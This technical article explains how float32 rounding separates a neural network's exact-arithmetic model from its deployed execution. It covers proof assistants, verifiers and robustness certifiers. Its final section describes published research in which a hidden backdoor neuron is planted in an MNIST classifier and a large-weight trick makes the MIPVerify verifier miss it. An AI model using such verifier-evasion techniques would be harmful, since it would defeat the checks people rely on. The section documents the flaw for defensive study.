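# Float32 neural networks and their exact-arithmetic models in proof assistants

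## Float32 arithmetic, trained networks and proof assistants

A trained neural network consists of fixed numbers, called weights, and a rule for combining them with an input to produce an output. Software often stores the weights in float32, a 32-bit number format, and the processor rounds most of the sums and products it computes with them. Researchers use proof assistants, which are programs for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check step by step, to prove facts about networks, for instance that a small change to an image cannot change the label the network gives it. Such a proof needs a mathematical definition of the network, and the easiest definition to reason about treats the weights as exact numbers and never rounds. Because the network in use does round, it can give a different answer on the same input, so a property proved for the exact network can fail to hold for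 the one in use.

### The float32 format

Float32 is scientific notation in base two. One bit holds the sign, eight bits hold the exponent, and 23 bits hold the digits, which together form the significand. In base two the leading digit of an ordinary ("normal") number is always 1, so the format leaves it out, and 23 stored bits give 24 bits of precision. Boldo, Jeannerod and colleagues (2023), in *Floating-point arithmetic*, a survey of the subject, use an equivalent definition in whole numbers that is easier to argue with. Every finite float32 number has the form

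M × 2^(e − 23)

where M is an integer of size at most 2²⁴ − 1 and e is an integer from −126 to 127.

Every finite float32 number is an ordinary fraction, but some fractions, even short decimals such as 0.1, have no exact float32 form. Rounding 0.1 to the nearest float32 number gives 13,421,773 × 2⁻²⁷, which is about 0.1000000015.

Float32 numbers are also unevenly spaced. Between 1 and 2, neighboring numbers are 2⁻²³ apart, and this gap doubles at each power of two, reaching 1 at 2²³ and 2 at 2²⁴ (16,777,216). Float32 contains every whole number up to 2²⁴ but no odd numbers above it. The first missing whole number is 16,777,217. Because it is odd, writing it as an integer M times a power of two requires an M at least as large as the number itself, and the largest M allowed is 16,777,215.

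Float32's exponent cannot go below −126, so nonzero numbers smaller than 2⁻¹²⁶ in magnitude are stored as "subnormal" numbers, which have no leading 1 and carry fewer significant bits as they shrink, down to the smallest, 2⁻¹⁴⁹. *IEEE 754 Machine Numbers and Machine Arithmetic* gives a reason for having them: without subnormals, a computer can evaluate x > y as true but x − y > 0 as false. Results beyond about 3.4 × 10³⁸ in magnitude overflow, and under the usual rounding rule the processor returns plus or minus infinity. Operations with no sensible answer, such as 0/0 or infinity minus infinity, return NaN, "not a number". There are also two zeros, +0 and −0, which compare as equal even though 1/(+0) is +∞ and 1/(−0) is −∞.

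The real numbers do not include infinities or NaN, so a proof over the reals has no case for them. If one part of a large sum overflows to +∞ and another to −∞, the float32 total is NaN, even if the true total is small. Every ordering comparison with NaN is false, so a network whose outputs are NaN has no highest-scoring class in the usual sense.

### Rounding, and why the order of a sum matters

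The sum or product of two float32 numbers is usually not a float32 number, so it must be rounded. IEEE 754, the standard for floating-point arithmetic, first appeared in 1985 and was revised in 2008 and 2019. *What Is IEEE Standard Arithmetic* (2020) explains its central rule, which is that the processor must return what it would get by calculating to infinite precision and then rounding to the format. The default is to round to the nearest float32 number. When the exact result lies halfway between two neighbours, the processor takes the one whose M is even. This tie rule has no bias up or down, which helps in long sums.

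The standard requires this "correct rounding" for addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, square root and the fused multiply-add, an instruction that computes a × b + c with one rounding instead of two. It only recommends correct rounding for functions such as the exponential. Two machines that follow the standard can therefore compute different values for the same exponential, though they must get the same result for a single addition in the same format and rounding mode.

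Correct rounding gives a simple error bound. If a and b are float32 numbers and the exact result of an operation on them lies in the normal range, then

computed(a ∘ b) = (a ∘ b)(1 + δ), with |δ| ≤ u = 2⁻²⁴

where ∘ stands for any of the four basic operations. The number u, about 0.00000006, is the unit roundoff: the largest relative error of one correctly rounded operation in the normal range. Boldo and colleagues describe this equation as the basis of most rounding error analysis. It needs care near zero. A product that lands among the subnormals can lose all its relative accuracy, and the bound there is an absolute one, 2⁻¹⁵⁰. Sums and differences that small are exact.

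The bound covers a single operation, not a calculation made of several. For example, evaluating 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 from left to right in float32 gives 0 instead of 1. The exact first sum, 16,777,217, is halfway between the float32 numbers 16,777,216 and 16,777,218. Written as 2 × M, these have M = 8,388,608 and M = 8,388,609. Ties round to the number with even M, so the sum becomes 16,777,216, and subtracting 16,777,216 leaves 0.

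The rounding error in the first step was one part in 16,777,217, within the bound. The subtraction in the second step was exact, but it removed the large part of the number, so the earlier error was now as large as the answer.

Doing the subtraction first gives (16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1, which is correct. Float32 addition is therefore not associative, meaning that (a + b) + c and a + (b + c) can differ. The result also depends on precision. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, point out that the left-to-right sum gives 0 in float32 but 1 in the 64-bit format, which can represent 16,777,217 exactly.

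Errors in long sums can be harder to notice. A program that repeatedly adds 1/8 to a float32 total makes no error until the total reaches 2,097,152. At that point adjacent float32 values are 1/4 apart, so adding 1/8 gives a result halfway between two of them, which rounds back down, and the total stops growing.

### Networks, robustness and verifiers

Long sums are most of what a neural network computes. The simplest design is the feed-forward network, in which data passes through a series of layers. A layer takes a list of numbers x and computes, for each of its outputs i,

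zᵢ = bᵢ + Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ xⱼ

The matrix W holds the layer's weights and the vector b its biases, so computing z takes one matrix product and one addition. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) network then replaces each zᵢ with max(0, zᵢ) and passes the result to the next layer. The last layer usually omits the maximum. A classifier returns the class with the largest final number. Each neuron computes one zᵢ and its maximum, so a neuron with a thousand inputs adds a thousand products and a bias. The formula does not specify the order of these additions, because order does not affect a sum of real numbers.

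A neuron with two inputs is enough to show the consequences:

N(x₁, x₂) = max(0, 16,777,216·x₁ + x₂ − 16,777,216)

The example network has weights 16,777,216 and 1 and bias −16,777,216. At the input (1, 1), exact arithmetic gives 1, while float32 arithmetic from left to right gives 0. The weights and bias are contrived to make the rounding show up in whole numbers. In a typical trained network, the weights are far smaller and rounding shifts the output by a tiny fraction.

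Many proofs about classifiers concern robustness. A classifier is robust at an input if it predicts the same class for every input within a given distance. For images, the distance is often the largest change to any one pixel. Suppose that N drives an alarm that sounds when the output is above zero, and that x₁ is fixed at 1 while x₂ varies by up to 0.5 around 1. By the formula, the output equals x₂, which stays between 0.5 and 1.5, so the alarm always sounds and the decision is robust to this change. In float32, evaluating the formula from left to right gives 0 for every x₂ from 0.5 to 1 and 2 for every x₂ from just above 1 to 1.5, so the alarm is silent over half the range.

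A verifier is a program that claims to prove a property of a network for all inputs in a region. Nobody can test every input in such a region for a network of realistic size. Szász and colleagues describe a verifier's possible answers as true, false and unknown. A verifier is sound if the property holds whenever the verifier answers true, and complete if it answers true whenever the property holds.

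Neither soundness nor completeness is much use alone, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound and one that always answers "true" is complete. A more realistic example is a program that searches hard for an input that violates the property and answers "true" if it finds none. If it runs the network as deployed, it is complete for that network, because it always answers "true" when no such input exists. It is not sound, because the search can miss an input that does exist.

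Sound but incomplete methods usually propagate bounds through the network layer by layer. From the smallest and largest value of each input, they compute bounds on each zᵢ, then on the values in the next layer, and so on to the output. These bounds are often too wide to decide whether the property holds, and the method then returns "unknown". Methods that aim to be both sound and complete face an NP-complete problem, for which no known algorithm stays fast as networks grow.

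All of these definitions refer to a property of "the network". That phrase is ambiguous for the alarm neuron because the property holds for the formula but not for the left-to-right float32 calculation.

### Proof assistants and their kernels

Verifiers are large programs and can have bugs. A proof assistant reduces the amount of software that a reader has to trust. The best known are Rocq (formerly Coq), Lean and Isabelle/HOL. The user defines the objects of interest, states a theorem about them and builds a proof, usually with tactics, which are small programs that search for proof steps. The proof counts only if the kernel, a small program inside the proof assistant, accepts it. The kernel is the part that the reader has to trust.

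Lean's reference manual explains that each tactic produces a proof term for the kernel to check, so a bug in a tactic does not threaten the soundness of the system. *What is the kernel?* says that "citizen scientists" can write their own kernels, though doing so takes more than an afternoon. One tool for Lean can check a proof with both the official kernel and nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust, so that a bug in only one of them does not let a false proof through.

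The manual section on validating proofs in Lean distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means. The kernel checks only the first. If a user defines "the network" as the unrounded formula and proves a theorem about it, the kernel will accept a correct proof without checking the program that runs on the graphics card.

Some theorems need hardly any proof because the kernel can establish them by computation, which is called kernel evaluation. For example, Lean's kernel can prove that 2 + 2 is not 5 by applying the definition of addition to get 4 and comparing it with 5. Rocq's kernel can do the same. Isabelle/HOL's kernel builds theorems from basic inference rules, so a calculation there becomes a chain of rewriting steps, unless the user chooses to trust generated code.

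Evaluation can also settle statements about infinitely many inputs. The user first writes a checking program inside the proof assistant and proves, once, that if the checker returns "true" on some data then the network has the property. The kernel then only has to run the checker. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026), a library for defining, running and verifying neural networks in Lean, uses theorems of this kind to accept the output of outside verifiers without trusting them. An outside verifier can be large and buggy without making the result unsound, because the checker rejects data that does not establish the property.

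The drawback is that kernels calculate slowly and networks need a lot of calculation. Lean also allows native evaluation, in which compiled code does the calculation and the kernel accepts the result without checking it. The reader must then also trust the compiler and the low-level implementations of the operations, and Lean records this by listing an extra axiom among those the theorem depends on. Proofs that use native evaluation cannot be rechecked by the external checkers that work on other Lean proofs.

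Whether a kernel can evaluate a network depends on the kind of numbers the network uses. An integer is a finite string of digits, and a kernel can add, multiply and compare integers by rule. A rational number is a pair of integers. The kernel adds a/b and c/d by computing (ad + bc)/bd, and compares them by multiplying out the denominators. These calculations always end and give exact results. A ReLU network uses only multiplication, addition and the maximum, so with rational weights and a rational input its output is also rational. The kernel can therefore check "N(1, 1) = 1" by calculating with fractions.

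A real number is in general an infinite object, such as a sequence of fractions that converges to a limit. Two such sequences may agree for a million terms and still have different limits, and no algorithm can decide in every case whether two real numbers are equal. Mathematical libraries therefore use a logical principle that any two real numbers are either equal or not equal, which works in proofs but gives no way to compute which is the case. In Lean this principle comes from an axiom called `Classical.choice`, and the manual gives an example in which evaluation reaches the axiom, stops and reports failure.

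The kernel generally cannot run a network over the reals on an input, but theorems about real numbers are still provable. The user or a tactic proves that a particular real expression equals a particular fraction, and the kernel checks the proof.

Floating-point numbers are more like integers, since a float32 number is only 32 bits. A kernel can evaluate float32 arithmetic if someone has defined the operations inside the logic, and formal libraries that do this exist for all three proof assistants. According to the *Floating-Point Numbers* chapter of Lean's current manual, Lean's built-in float types now have a logical model, and the kernel can calculate with addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and square root. George and colleagues treat these types as opaque to the kernel, which is no longer true. The kernel still cannot evaluate the exponential or the hyperbolic tangent, both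 common in networks other than the plain ReLU kind, according to Lean's *Init.Data.Float.Float32*.

### Three functions with the same weights

One file of trained weights gives rise to at least three different mathematical functions.

The exact model is the function a network computes when its weights are read as exact numbers and its arithmetic is rational or real, without rounding. The specified float execution performs the operations in one stated order and rounds each as IEEE 754 prescribes. The deployed execution is what the actual software and hardware compute, using their own choice of order, precision and instructions. The deviation is the difference between a float execution's result and the exact model's result on the same input.

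| Function | Arithmetic | Order of the sum | N(1, 1) | Deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact model | rational or real | makes no difference | 1 | none |
| Specified float execution, left to right | float32, rounding to nearest | (16,777,216·x₁ + x₂) − 16,777,216 | 0 | −1 |
| Specified float execution, bias first | float32, rounding to nearest | (16,777,216·x₁ − 16,777,216) + x₂ | 1 | 0 |
| Deployed execution | depends on library and chip | depends on library and chip | 0 or 1 | −1 or 0 |

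The two middle rows use the same weights and rounding but are different functions because they add the terms in different orders. A specification must therefore include the order of the sum to define a function. TorchLean's *Floating Point Semantics* ties each theorem about a float32 sum to one fixed tree of additions.

It also specifies execution in two versions. One does each operation on real numbers and rounds the result, which is convenient for proving error bounds. The other works on the 32 bits themselves, with infinities, NaN and signed zeros. Lean theorems connect the two for calculations that stay finite. The first version cannot represent a NaN, so an error bound proved with it does not apply to a calculation that overflows.

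The deployed execution is the hardest of the three to define precisely. According to Lean's manual, floating-point behaviour can change with the hardware, operating system, compiler, library versions and even compilation flags. Boldo and colleagues report that most general-purpose processors follow IEEE 754 and that graphics processors have improved a good deal, but that chips built for machine learning are "nowhere near this state", often for lack of clear documentation. Szász and colleagues define the deployed network as a function of the input and an environment, which includes the number format, hardware, software optimizations and order of operations. Where the order can vary between runs, the function returns a set of possible outputs.

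The definitions used in a theorem about a network determine which of the three functions it describes. The statement "For every x₂ between 0.5 and 1.5, N(1, x₂) is greater than 0" is true of the exact model, and any of the three proof assistants will accept a proof of it, but it is false for float32 arithmetic from left to right. The proof is correct, and using more digits in the verifier would not remove the discrepancy. Szász and colleagues stress that verifying in full precision still verifies the exact model, unless the deployed network also runs in full precision.

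A theorem about the specified float execution is closer to the deployed network, but applying it to that network requires the further assumption that the processor and its software produce the specified bits. Lean's developers support this assumption for their own float types with extensive tests on every supported platform. In TorchLean it is a named hypothesis, `RuntimeFloat32MatchesIEEE32Exec`, which a user must supply to apply a theorem about the Lean definition to Lean's runtime float32 arithmetic.

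## The exact model: a float32 network read in rational or real arithmetic

Before a proof assistant can check a theorem about a trained network, someone has to define the network in the assistant's logic. For a ReLU network, this definition is short. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) defines a vector as a non-empty list of numbers, a matrix as a list of vectors of equal length, and a network as a list of matrices with compatible dimensions. A recursive function applies the matrices in turn, with ReLU after every layer except the last.

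The remaining steps are to fill in the entries and choose what kind of numbers they are. Choosing rational or real numbers gives the exact model.

### Importing the weights

Every finite float32 number is dyadic, meaning an integer divided by a power of two, so a program can copy a weight into the logic without loss. It reads the 32 bits, separates the sign, exponent and significand, and writes down the integer and the power of two. Infinities and NaN are not dyadic, so an importer has to reject a file that contains them.

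Weights can lose accuracy when they are written as decimal text. Every dyadic number has a finite decimal expansion, because 1/2ᵏ equals 5ᵏ/10ᵏ, but the expansion is often long and most software prints a shorter one. Another float32 program can still recover the stored weight from "0.1" by rounding it to 13,421,773 × 2⁻²⁷. In a proof assistant, however, 0.1 normally means exactly 1/10, which differs from the stored weight by 1/671,088,640 and is not dyadic, because its denominator has a factor of 5. Large weights can change too. For example, 16,777,216 becomes 16,777,200 when printed to six significant digits. If a theorem uses the printed numbers instead of the stored weights, it describes a different network.

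*Formalizing Neural Networks* (Brucker and Stell, 2025) presents an Isabelle/HOL package that imports networks from TensorFlow.js, a JavaScript machine learning library. TensorFlow.js stores a network's structure in a text file and its weights and biases in a separate binary file. According to the Archive of Formal Proofs' *Theory TensorFlow_Import*, the import decodes the binary file inside Isabelle.

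Decimals still caused confusion when people discussed the result. Paulson (2025), in *AFP entry Neural_Networks*, a message to the archive's mailing list, quotes Brucker's account of one weight. Brucker had decoded it by hand as 0.070820772089064121246337890625, while a small C program printed 0.00708207720890641212. The figures differ by a factor of ten, and only the smaller can be right for a float32 weight, since 15,208,645/2³¹ is exactly 0.0070820772089064121246337890625. The larger equals 76,043,225/2³⁰, and its odd numerator needs 27 bits, more than the 24 that float32 allows. Presumably a zero got lost in copying. The C program's figure stops after 20 decimal places, so as an exact fraction it equals neither of these values.

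Paulson supposed that correct conversion algorithms had existed for decades and wondered whether anyone had formalized one. In the same thread, *AFP entry Neural_Networks*, Makarius (2025) pointed out that Poly/ML, which Isabelle runs on, had just changed its treatment of reals, and asked if someone could check whether it was now more or less correct. An importer that stores the pair (15,208,645, −31) avoids these questions.

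Image programs commonly scale an input pixel value k, from 0 to 255, to k/255. Because 255 is odd, k/255 is dyadic only for k = 0 and k = 255, so the float32 network receives a rounded value for every other k. A theorem about the exact model has to specify whether its input is k/255 or the rounded value.

### How fast exact numbers grow

Exact arithmetic keeps every digit, so the numbers get longer as they pass through the network. Suppose that a layer's weights, multiplied by a suitable power of two, are integers of at most b bits, and that its incoming values are likewise integers of at most d bits. A b-bit integer is smaller than 2ᵇ, so each product is smaller than 2^(b + d), and a sum of n products is smaller than n × 2^(b + d). The sum therefore fits in

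b + d + log₂ n bits,

with the logarithm rounded up. A bias counts as one more term in the sum, provided that its last digit is no finer than those of the products. ReLU adds nothing, since it returns either its input or 0. Each layer thus adds b + log₂ n bits to the width, and the width grows linearly with depth.

The value of b is usually larger than 24. A float32 significand has 24 bits, but the same power of two must scale all the weights of the layer to integers, so b also depends on how far apart their exponents are. If the nonzero weights are at least 2⁻²⁰ and less than 1 in magnitude, the last bit of the smallest has place value 2⁻⁴³ and b is 43. Over the whole float32 range, b would be 277.

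One of the networks in Tobler and colleagues' experiments classifies MNIST's 784-pixel images of handwritten digits and has eight hidden layers of 128 neurons. With weights in the range just described and pixels given as 8-bit integers, the first layer's sums need up to 8 + 43 + 10 = 61 bits. Each of the eight later weight matrices adds up to 43 + 7 = 50 bits, so the outputs need up to 461 bits. Numbers of this length are manageable, and the exact model needs no more additions and multiplications than the float32 network.

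The growth is much faster when a network multiplies activations (the values that neurons pass on) with each other. The product of two d-bit numbers has up to 2d bits, so the width can double each time. After 20 such layers, an 8-bit input can grow to about 8.4 million bits, roughly a megabyte, even before counting the weights. Attention, the central operation in the networks behind today's chatbots, multiplies activations in this way. Its usual formula computes three matrices Q, K and V from the activations, multiplies Q by K, and later multiplies the result by V.

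### Division, square roots and exponentials

Sums, differences and products of dyadic numbers are dyadic, but quotients may not be. For example, 1/3 is not dyadic, because 1/3 = M/2ᵏ would make 3M a power of two, which is impossible. The same argument applies to 1/9, so a layer that averages nine neighboring values can produce outputs that are not dyadic.

The results are still rational, so a kernel can calculate with them, but their denominators can become unwieldy. Two dyadic numbers can be added over the larger of their denominators, whereas 1/3 + 1/5 + 1/7 has the denominator 105. In a layer that divides by a quantity computed from the activations, each division can introduce a denominator that has no factors in common with the others.

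Other operations can give irrational results from rational inputs. The square root of 2 is irrational. The exponential eˣ and the hyperbolic tangent tanh x are irrational for every rational x except 0. Softmax turns a list of scores z into probabilities by dividing each e^(zᵢ) by the sum of all the e^(zⱼ). For rational scores, the result is rational only when all the scores are equal.

Such a value cannot be written as a fraction, but a kernel can check that it lies in an interval between two fractions. For example, the first five terms of the series for e are 1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/24 = 65/24, and the remaining terms add at most 1/96. So e lies between 65/24 and 87/32, or about 2.7083 and 2.7188. Later layers then calculate with intervals, so if the next layer multiplies e by −3, the result lies between −8.15625 and −8.125. This proves that 8 − 3e is negative, but proving that 8.155 − 3e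 is positive takes more terms of the series. George and colleagues let outside numerical libraries supply such intervals.

A ReLU classifier can avoid the problem even if it was trained with a final softmax. The exponential is increasing and all the probabilities have the same denominator, so in exact arithmetic the class with the highest score also has the highest probability. One can therefore leave out the softmax and prove the theorem about the rational scores.

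### A neuron with the wrong sign

The alarm neuron from the previous section kept its large constant in the bias. Moving the constant to a third weight makes room for a small bias:

z(x₁, x₂, x₃) = 16,777,216·x₁ + x₂ − 16,777,216·x₃ − 1/2

The weights are 2²⁴, 1 and −2²⁴. The neuron is in the last layer, so the network does not take a maximum after it, and it decides "yes" if z is positive and "no" otherwise. All four parameters are float32 numbers, and a careful import reproduces them exactly. The calculation at the input (1, 1, 1) is as follows.

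| Running total | Exact model | Float32, left to right |
|---|---|---|
| First product | 16,777,216 | 16,777,216 |
| Add 1 | 16,777,217 | 16,777,216 |
| Subtract 16,777,216 | 1 | 0 |
| Subtract 1/2 | 1/2 | −1/2 |

The number 16,777,217 needs 25 significant bits, one more than float32 has. The deviation is −1, twice the size of the exact output, and the decision changes from "yes" to "no".

A kernel can use integer arithmetic to prove that the exact output is positive. Multiplying every term by 2 removes the fraction and gives 33,554,432 + 2 − 33,554,432 − 1 = 1, which is greater than 0.

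As with the alarm neuron, the proof is valid, but its conclusion is false for the float32 run. Applying the conclusion to that run requires the extra assumption that the network does not round.

### Number types in existing formalizations

Researchers who write formal developments have known about this assumption for years, and several state it. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) distinguishes rounding in the network's execution from rounding in the certification tool's calculations. Exact arithmetic in the tool removes only the tool's rounding.

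Selsam, Liang and Dill (2017), in *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics*, describe Certigrad, a system for training networks that they wrote and verified in an early version of Lean. Its numbers are real numbers. Instead of constructing the reals, they assumed by axiom that a type of reals exists, along with an integral and the usual rules for both. They warn that one careless axiom is enough to invalidate every proof. For example, assuming x/x = 1 for all x, including 0, gives 0 = 0 × (0/0) = (0 × 0)/0 = 0/0 = 1. Their first axioms left out some conditions on integrals, which they added later.

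Certigrad uses random sampling to estimate the gradient, which shows how to change the weights to reduce the network's error. Its main theorem is that these estimates are correct on average if certain gradients and integrals exist. Proving such theorems reveals mistakes in the algebra. One small example gives the wrong derivative, 1/(1 + eˣ), and its proof got stuck on the false equation 1/(1 + eˣ) = eˣ/(1 + eˣ), whose right side is the correct derivative.

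To run the system, Selsam and colleagues replaced the real numbers with floating-point numbers and the matrix operations with Eigen, an optimized library. They write that using floating-point numbers "technically invalidates the specification", but argue that rounding errors are well understood, could be ruled out in principle, and are not the kind of error their method is meant to catch.

This position is reasonable for training. A gradient with a tiny relative error still points in nearly the right direction, and when they trained a small network, its error fell at the same rate as in TensorFlow, though each pass through the data took 7% longer. The position is weaker for a theorem about a network's decision, because a tiny error can reverse the decision.

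In their Isabelle/HOL package, Brucker and Stell formalize trained feed-forward networks in two ways, prove the two equivalent, and verify safety and correctness properties of several examples. Users can then prove a property in whichever form is more convenient. The equivalence is only between the two Isabelle/HOL definitions, so a claim about the TensorFlow.js program would need a further link from those definitions to the program.

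### Checking a verifier's proofs in exact arithmetic

Other projects use exact arithmetic to check a verifier's answers. Marabou, a verifier for ReLU networks, searches a region of inputs for one that produces a bad output. When it finds none, it can write out a proof, which a separate and much simpler program checks. The first such checker was a C++ program that used floating-point arithmetic, so rounding could affect its answers. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues rewrote it in Imandra, an industrial prover that is also a programming language (*A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, 2024). Imandra's numbers have arbitrary precision, and an earlier paper on the project, *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023), explains that programs extracted from Imandra keep it.

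The calculation inside the checker is elementary. Desmartin and colleagues use a network with two hidden neurons:

f₁ = max(0, 2x₁ + x₂), f₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁), y = 2f₂ − f₁

The inputs x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1, and the question is whether y can reach 4. Marabou splits the problem into the case where f₂ is 0 and the case where f₂ equals x₂ − x₁. In the first case, any solution would have to satisfy the following:

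- 2f₂ − f₁ − y = 0
- −f₂ ≥ 0
- f₁ ≥ 0
- y − 4 ≥ 0

If we add the left side of the equation, twice the first inequality's left side, and the left sides of the other two inequalities, all the variables cancel and the total is −4. If a solution existed, the total would be zero or more, so this case has no solution. A similar calculation rules out the other case.

Marabou only has to supply the multipliers for the equations, which here are 1 for the equation above and 0 for the two equations that define the hidden neurons' sums. The checker then works out the multipliers for the inequalities (2, 1 and 1) that make the variables cancel, and the two sets together form the witness. Marabou can find its multipliers with floating-point arithmetic and make small errors. The checker computes the combination exactly and rejects the proof if the total is not negative.

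Desmartin and colleagues proved in Imandra that if a witness passes this test, no real numbers satisfy the equations and bounds. They also proved that the splits cover every case and that Marabou's eight rules for tightening bounds are correct. They left for future work a single theorem that combines these results and covers the whole checker.

On 90 problems from a robot navigation benchmark, the checker took about 106 seconds on average, compared with 0.05 seconds for the C++ version. Desmartin and colleagues believe that much of the difference comes from data structures chosen to make the proofs easier, and that faster ones would help.

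In this work a network is a function from real vectors to real vectors, so the proved theorems concern the exact model, whatever arithmetic the checker uses. The checker reads the proof from a JSON text file, so the weights in the theorem are the ones that Marabou printed.

### A robustness certifier that computes in rationals

Tobler and colleagues verified a program that decides whether a classifier is robust at an input. They wrote it in Dafny, a programming language that compiles a program only after an automatic prover has shown that it meets its specification. Dafny's real numbers compile to arbitrary-precision fractions, so rounding happens only where the programmer deliberately adds it.

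The method relies on a Lipschitz bound, a limit on how fast an output can change as the input moves. Let N(v) be the list of class scores for an input v, and let L be a number such that the difference between the scores of classes j and i changes by at most L × ‖v − u‖ when the input moves from v to u. Here ‖v − u‖ is the ordinary Euclidean distance. If j is the winning class at v, no input within distance ε can let class i overtake it as long as

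N(v)ⱼ − N(v)ᵢ > ε × L

The certifier tests this inequality for every class i other than j, using a separate L for each. The test takes about 8 milliseconds per output, regardless of the network's size.

Computing L takes longer, but the program does it only once per network. The operator norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. ReLU never increases the distance between two vectors, so the hidden layers together stretch distances by at most the product of their matrices' operator norms. L is that product times the length of the difference between rows j and i of the last matrix.

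An earlier certifier by Leino, Wang and Fredrikson estimated the norms by power iteration, which approaches the true value from below. An estimate that is too low makes L too small, so the certifier can certify inputs that are not robust. Tobler and colleagues use Gram iteration, which approaches the true value from above. Each step replaces a matrix M with MᵀM, which squares the operator norm. After n steps, the method takes the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries), which is never smaller than the operator norm, and then takes the square root n times.

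Exact fractions make this slow, because each step multiplies entries together and doubles their width. After the 11 steps used for the MNIST network, a 24-bit entry would have grown to about 49,000 bits. To prevent this growth, the program divides the matrix by an upper bound on its Frobenius norm at each step and truncates every entry to 16 decimal places, so each entry needs about 54 bits. It adds a bound on the truncation error to its estimate, so the estimate remains an upper bound. The square root of a rational number can be irrational, so the program instead computes a fraction that is provably at least as large as the root.

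Tobler and colleagues justify this effort with three flaws they found in Leino and colleagues' implementation, two of which were programming errors. One of these errors made the old certifier underestimate L when they repeatedly halved the weights of one layer and doubled those of the next. For a network altered this way, the certifier reported that 98.42% of 10,000 test images were correctly classified and robust at distance 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found a nearby misclassified image for 8,682 of the images it had certified.

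The third flaw came from rounding. The example is a network with one input x and two scores, t·x and −t·x, where t is 2⁻¹²⁶, the smallest normal float32 number. Computing a norm involves squaring numbers of this size, which gives 0 in float32, so the old certifier computed L as 0 and certified every output at every distance. The true value of L is 2t, about 2.4 × 10⁻³⁸. The verified program returns about 7.3 × 10⁻¹², which is far too large but safe. The overestimate comes from the program's rule for when to stop refining a square root.

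Rounding also changes the result when the same toy network itself runs in float32. At x = −t, the exact scores are −t² and t², so the second class wins. In float32, both scores are 0, and the usual tie-breaking rule picks the first class.

On real models, exact arithmetic was slow but barely reduced the share of images certified. For MNIST at distance 0.3, the verified program certified 95.74% of test images, against 95.76% for the unverified one. Computing the norms took 17 minutes on a laptop for MNIST, and 19 hours for a network that classifies CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs. Murray, one of the three researchers, later called exact rational norms prohibitively slow at scale.

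The theorem covers only networks with dense ReLU layers and no biases, and its proof takes a few facts about norms as axioms. Most importantly, Tobler and colleagues state that their specification applies the network in real arithmetic while an actual implementation uses floating point, and they call closing this gap a key direction for future work. Murray has since found nearby inputs that refute some of the certificates when the network runs in float32.

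The theorem also covers less than a user may expect. The certifier takes a list of scores, and its guarantee applies to every input whose exact scores are that list. In practice the scores come from a floating-point run of the network, so they generally differ from the image's exact scores.

For the three-weight neuron, L is the length of the weight vector, about 23.7 million, since the bias has no effect on how fast the output changes. Given the float32 output −1/2, the method certifies the answer "no" within a distance of about 2 × 10⁻⁸ of the input. That certificate is correct for the input (1, 0, 1), whose exact output is −1/2, but wrong for the input that produced the float32 output, (1, 1, 1), where the exact model answers "yes".

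## False robustness guarantees caused by rounding error

The certificate for the three-weight neuron was wrong because the network rounded, even though the verifier's arithmetic was exact. Verifiers usually round too, which can lead them to a wrong conclusion even about the exact-arithmetic model. Either kind of rounding can produce a false certificate, a claim of robustness that fails for some nearby input when the network runs. A kernel that rechecks the verifier's work in exact arithmetic catches the verifier's rounding errors but not the network's.

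### Rounding in the verifier's own calculations

MIPVerify, a verifier by Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, aims to be both sound and complete. It turns a robustness question into a mixed-integer linear program, which is a list of linear equations and inequalities in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. Take a ReLU y = max(0, z) whose input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number h. It becomes four inequalities with an extra unknown a that must be 0 or 1:

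y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ h·a, y ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

If a is 1, the second and fourth inequalities force y to equal z. If a is 0, the first and third force y to be 0. More inequalities describe the permitted inputs and require the network to choose some other class. If the whole program has no solution, no permitted input changes the class, and MIPVerify reports that the network is robust.

MIPVerify leaves the search for a solution to a general-purpose solver such as Gurobi. Solvers of this kind calculate in 64-bit floating point (float64) and rearrange the problem by rules that are often trade secrets. Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, built networks on which this rearrangement changes the answer. The important neuron in their simplest network computes

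C = max(0, ω·B − ω + 1)

where ω is a very large weight and B is the output of an earlier neuron. B is 1 for every input x from 0 to 0.5 and smaller for larger x. The exact value of C is therefore 1 for x up to 0.5, and the network picks one class. Just above 0.5, C drops to 0 and the network picks the other class.

The network adds the bias last, and (ω − ω) + 1 = 1, so its float64 output matches the exact model's. A solver that adds the 1 before it subtracts ω loses the 1 to rounding, as float32 did in the alarm neuron, because float64 numbers just above 2⁵⁴ are 4 apart. The solver then computes C as 0 everywhere, so the whole input range seems to belong to one class.

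Zombori and colleagues built 8,500 networks by combining 17 values of ω, from 2⁵⁴ to 2⁷⁰, with 500 values of another weight. They used MIPVerify to check whether each network classifies any input between 0 and 1 differently from the input 0.75. Every network classifies all inputs up to 0.5 differently, but MIPVerify found no such input for any network with any of the three solvers (Gurobi, CPLEX or GLPK).

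Weights of this size are easy to spot, but a large factor can also come from multiplying many ordinary weights in successive layers. When Zombori and colleagues spread the factor ω over 20 or 50 layers, MIPVerify still gave the wrong answer in every case with ω above 2⁵⁴, and in 92% to 99% of cases with ω equal to 2⁵⁴.

They also put such a neuron into a real image classifier, where it worked as a hidden switch, or backdoor. The classifier reads MNIST digits and had been trained to resist changes of up to 0.1 in each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. The top left pixel is black in every MNIST image. If it is slightly brighter, the altered network shifts its answer by one digit. A change of about 0.05 to that pixel is enough to change the answer for any test image, so MIPVerify should have reported that 100% of the test images were misclassified or vulnerable. It reported 4.38%, the same figure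 as for the unaltered network.

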